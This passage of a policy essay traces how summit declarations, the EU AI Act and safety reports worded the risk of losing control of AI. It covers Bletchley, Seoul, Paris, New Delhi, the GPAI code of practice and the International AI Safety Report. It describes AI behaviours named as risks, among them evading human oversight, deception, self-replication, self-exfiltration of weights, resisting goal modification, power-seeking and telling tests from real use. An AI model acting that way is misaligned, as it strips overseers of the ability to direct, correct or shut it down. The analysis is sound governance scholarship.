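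The wording of these principles differs greatly from the control phrase. The OECD's five principles are inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, "robustness, security and safety", and accountability. They describe qualities of a good system, and neither control nor alignment is among the headings. A government can ask for safe AI, as it can for safe lifts, without believing that the product might escape its makers' control. The demand for safety arguably still covers misaligned systems, since a system that pursues the wrong goal is not safe.

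UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI had the widest support. The Lowy Institute notes that all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member then, having left at the end of 2018, and it returned only in 2023. Washington and Beijing had therefore not both agreed to the recommendation, whatever it contains on human control.

The declaration's closest rival, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, appeared two days earlier, on 30 October 2023. This voluntary guidance lists seven groups of risks for companies to pay attention to, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an Australian technology report in Information Age, describes this as "a tacit endorsement" of the view that AI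 might threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

That reads a lot into one line of a long list, though the line is more concrete than anything in the declaration. Self-copying would make a loss of control very hard to reverse, since people would have to find and stop every copy. But the line describes an ability, and the code does not distinguish between a model that copies itself on its operator's instructions and one that does so against its operator's wishes. The code mentions neither alignment nor human intent, and where it uses the word "control" of AI, it means an AI system's capacity to control physical equipment. Like the declaration, the code does pair causes, covering risks "whether accidental or intentional".

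China had used the plainest language of all. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two days after the date on the British draft. In the text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China calls on research and development bodies to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In July, China's ambassador had already urged the UN Security Council to give priority to human control of AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

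The Chinese sentence is stronger than the control phrase because it asks developers to do something, but weaker because it doesn't explain why AI might leave human control. The sentence makes it less likely that China objected to the subject of control during the October negotiations, although Beijing might still have disliked the draft's picture of AI systems that seek influence. The initiative doesn't count as an earlier intergovernmental agreement. The United Nations circulated it as a General Assembly document, but it remained one government's position.

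Any claim that the sentence was the first of its kind also has to exclude military AI, because governments had been discussing human control over autonomous weapons for about ten years. Those talks were mainly about whether a person should authorise the use of force, and less about whether a general-purpose system shares its operator's aims.

The case for calling the Bletchley Declaration the first of its kind is fairly narrow. It appears to be the first statement on civilian AI in which a broad group of governments, including the United States and China, named problems of controlling frontier systems as a source of substantial risk and connected them with alignment. The G7 had warned of self-replicating models two days earlier, and China had demanded human control two weeks earlier, but neither had mentioned that a system might not do what people intend.

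## What did later summits and laws do with the wording?

None of the statements governments agreed at the next three summits repeats the control phrase, but the European Union repeated it in a recital of its AI Act. The EU's code of practice for AI companies and the scientific report that grew out of Bletchley have since defined loss of control, which the declaration did not.

### Seoul: evading human oversight

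Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on the first day. The words "control", "alignment", "oversight" and "catastrophic" don't occur in it, and "intent" occurs only in the name of an annexed document, a "Statement of Intent" on safety science. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and wrote almost nothing about what might go wrong. Governments at Bletchley had given frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the leaders in Seoul recognised only a "particular responsibility".

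The next day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went into far more detail. In it, 27 countries and the EU recognised "severe risks" from a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

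This wording fixes two weaknesses in earlier texts. "Propensity" covers what a system is disposed to do, which the Bletchley Declaration had left out. The ministers also included only copying that nobody has approved, a limit missing from the G7's warning about self-copying models. But they didn't specify whose approval counts, so a thief running a stolen model could give it permission to spread.

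The ministers' list is closer in substance to the British draft of October 2023, which referred to systems that "may seek to increase their own influence", than to the final declaration. The list is probably easier for a sceptical government to accept than the draft, because it describes behaviour that testers can look for. For example, they can check whether a model switched off a monitor without deciding whether the model *seeks* anything.

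The ministers kept Bletchley's pairing of misuse with control problems in a shorter form. They acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly "agentic" models, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. They gave "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" as an example of a safeguard, connecting oversight to frontier AI, which the Bletchley text does not do. They used "intent" only for their own plans and did not use "control" or "catastrophic".

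"Severe" replaced "catastrophic", and the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would count as severe unless the developer took adequate precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release, mentions this plan near the top. The ministers were more cautious about agentic models, for which they wanted "further empirical data".

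*Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), a report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, lists AI's "ability to dodge human control" among the dangers. The newspaper mentioned control in its opening sentence, although the ministers hadn't used the word. Some press coverage of Bletchley had missed the subject altogether. One report proves little, but a list of behaviours seems easier to notice than the phrase "issues of control".

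China did not sign the ministers' statement. The more explicit wording returned once China was no longer a party, which fits the theory that Beijing had objected to similar language in October 2023. But the other governments may instead have become more willing to accept it over the intervening six months. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the Chinese developer Zhipu among the sixteen companies that signed the summit's third main text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

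Those companies promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The governments made no promise as firm in Seoul. But TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* explains that each company would publish its own framework, saying when it would consider a severe risk "intolerable" and examining the model's potential for misuse. Each company therefore had considerable freedom to decide how seriously to take a model that evades its operators.

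### Paris: safety as one subject among many

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, contains none of the five words ("control", "alignment", "intent", "oversight" and "catastrophic"). The nearest thing to "alignment" is a promise to "align on-going governance efforts". The signatories wanted AI to be safe and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but the only risks they mentioned were those "to information integrity". The statement also leaves out the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose in time for Paris.

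The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries, including China, France and India, although one published list has 58 entries only because Estonia appears twice. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that Washington did not immediately explain its decision. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance had warned against "excessive regulation". A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would only sign up to initiatives "in the UK's national interest". That could cover almost any objection, so it doesn't show whether the British government regretted the absence of the language it had promoted at Bletchley.

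Vance's speech came too late to explain the omissions. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states voted on 6 February to endorse the statement, four days before the summit opened.

The organisers had deliberately widened the agenda. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe the preparations from the point of view of the Indian and French officials who led them. Their working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months and took "a broad lens", covering technical standards and ethics guidelines as well as safety frameworks. The summit's statement gives priority to access to AI, jobs and energy use, and its signatories noted that no earlier summit had discussed energy.

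The wider agenda in Paris was a reasonable answer to the critics of Bletchley, who had complained that the summit neglected present harms and shut out civil society. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the European consumer organisation BEUC were among the Paris signatories. But widening the agenda didn't require dropping the control problem. The Seoul ministers had covered energy use, jobs and digital divides in the same document as models that evade oversight. In Paris, governments abandoned a fairly precise description of the risk nine months after agreeing on it.

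### New Delhi: no mention of safety or risk

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, has by far the most signatories. Ninety countries have endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, as have the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Press reports give lower totals because some governments joined late. There were 88 endorsements on 21 February, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91.

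None of the five words appears in this text either, and neither do "safety" and "risk". A short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, whereas the control phrase is about what a system might do when nobody has attacked it. The section also uses "trustworthy" and "robust", which could be read as covering misaligned systems, but only by readers who already have them in mind.

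Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out that the declaration contains no concrete commitments. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated in Brussels on 10 February, has the same section on security as the final text, so nobody removed a warning during the summit. Any warning in an earlier draft was gone by 10 February.

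*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an American newsletter article, describes the summit as a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Most of that shift had already happened in Paris. The word "theoretical" was also out of date, because in the same month Bengio and colleagues reported that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and noted that the report highlights thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach. Of those two priorities, the declaration from the summit his government hosted kept only security.

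| Text | Endorsed by | Which of the five words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All five |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "Intent", in the name of an annex |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Oversight", "misalignment", and "intent" for the governments' own plans |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 or 58 countries and the EU | None |
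| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and the EU | None |

The hosts' aims seem to have mattered at least as much as the growing list of signatories in making the warnings disappear. Britain had called a meeting about dangers, while India called one about development. The longer list could explain the last two rows, but not the leaders' declaration from Seoul, whose eleven parties were mostly close partners and said no more about control than the ninety countries in New Delhi did.

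### The phrase in EU law

The EU adopted its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, the year after Bletchley. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, the official text of one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, pairs "potential intentional misuse" with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Both phrases match the Bletchley Declaration exactly, but the lawmakers attributed them only to "international approaches". They also left out "substantial" and "may arise" and wrote of a "need to pay attention" to the risks, so the recital does not indicate how large the control risk might be.

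Later in the same sentence of the recital, the lawmakers listed models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", which matches the wording of the G7's code of conduct. The Bletchley Declaration gave no example for the control phrase, while the recital at least includes one in the same list.

*Recitals*, part of an independent guide to the Act, describes its 180 recitals as the lawmakers' stated reasoning. A recital is not binding, but it can help a court or regulator interpret an unclear article. The relevant article defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on matters such as public safety or "society as a whole". The Act requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate these risks, according to a Commission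 press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Suppose a company tests a new model for its ability to help with weapons but never checks whether the model might evade its operators, arguing that such evasion isn't a systemic risk. A regulator could cite Recital 110 against that argument but could not penalise the company for breaching the recital, because recitals impose no obligations. The regulator would have to base its case on the article and use the recital as evidence of what the lawmakers meant by it.

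The binding part of the Act also contains wording that probably reflects the Bletchley discussions, though not the control phrase. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is very close to the declaration's definition of the frontier. The lawmakers may have taken this definition from the declaration or from a common source. It has more legal force than the control phrase because it helps determine which risks count as systemic.

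### What the code of practice adds

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of the most advanced models ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Citing Recital 110, it specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

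The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It adds that such risks "may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values", and lists seven other sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking behaviour". The Bletchley phrase about control left open who might lose control and what they would lose. The code specifies humans in general and three abilities that a company can test. It also treats misalignment as a possible cause, where the governments at Bletchley had written only "relating to", and its mention of power-seeking brings back a close relative of the idea that disappeared from the October 2023 draft.

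The code also has a separate list of tendencies that might make a model dangerous, with one entry for "misalignment with human intent" and another for misalignment with human values, which gives "disregard for fundamental rights" as its example. The agent that struck patients off a hospital's waiting list, as its manager intended, was aligned in the Bletchley sense but might not be under the code's second entry. (A single hospital's waiting list would not be a systemic risk, but a model that behaved this way everywhere could be.) The code still doesn't specify whose intent or values a model should follow.

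Signatories must also send regulators a first report if a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, within five days of learning of that involvement. Such breaches include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, out of secure storage. The code's definition of possible "insider threats" includes AI models, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the EU's later amendments to the Act, lists new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission body that receives these reports.

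The code's definition works less well for the gradual handover of decisions that worried Matt Clifford. A country that ran its whole benefits system on one model would technically be in control if it could still shut the model down, even if doing so would leave millions of people unpaid.

### When control is too costly to regain

The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues wrote under a mandate from the Bletchley summit, comes closer to covering that case. Its definition covers scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A benefits system too costly to switch off might meet the second condition, but whether it meets the first is debatable, since officials could still give the model instructions.

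The definition had changed since the 2025 edition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that draws on safety engineering, quotes the earlier version, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Whether a case meets that definition depends on whether people know how to regain control. If a self-copying model spread across the internet and the only remedy was to shut down most of the world's data centres, the path would be clear, so the 2025 definition would arguably exclude the case. The 2026 definition includes it because that remedy would be ruinous.

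*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition for planning emergency responses and argues that it limits the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. That claim is too strong, because the definition measures how hard it is to recover, not how much harm the system does. A self-copying program that sent mildly irritating spam would meet the definition if nobody could ever get rid of it, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe.

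Neither edition's definition mentions alignment or intent, so both describe the outcome without specifying its cause. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the expert panel that advised on the 2026 report. The published list includes China but not the United States. However, the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so no government has committed itself to the definition, unlike the wording of the summit texts.

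The report does keep Bletchley's division between what people intend and what they don't. It puts loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside reliability problems, and gives malicious use its own chapter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is not an agreement between governments, instead describes loss of control as ranging from accidental to intentional, and warns that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. Someone who released such a system knowing that nobody could recall it would cause a loss of control under the 2025 and 2026 definitions, but not an "unintended" issue of control.
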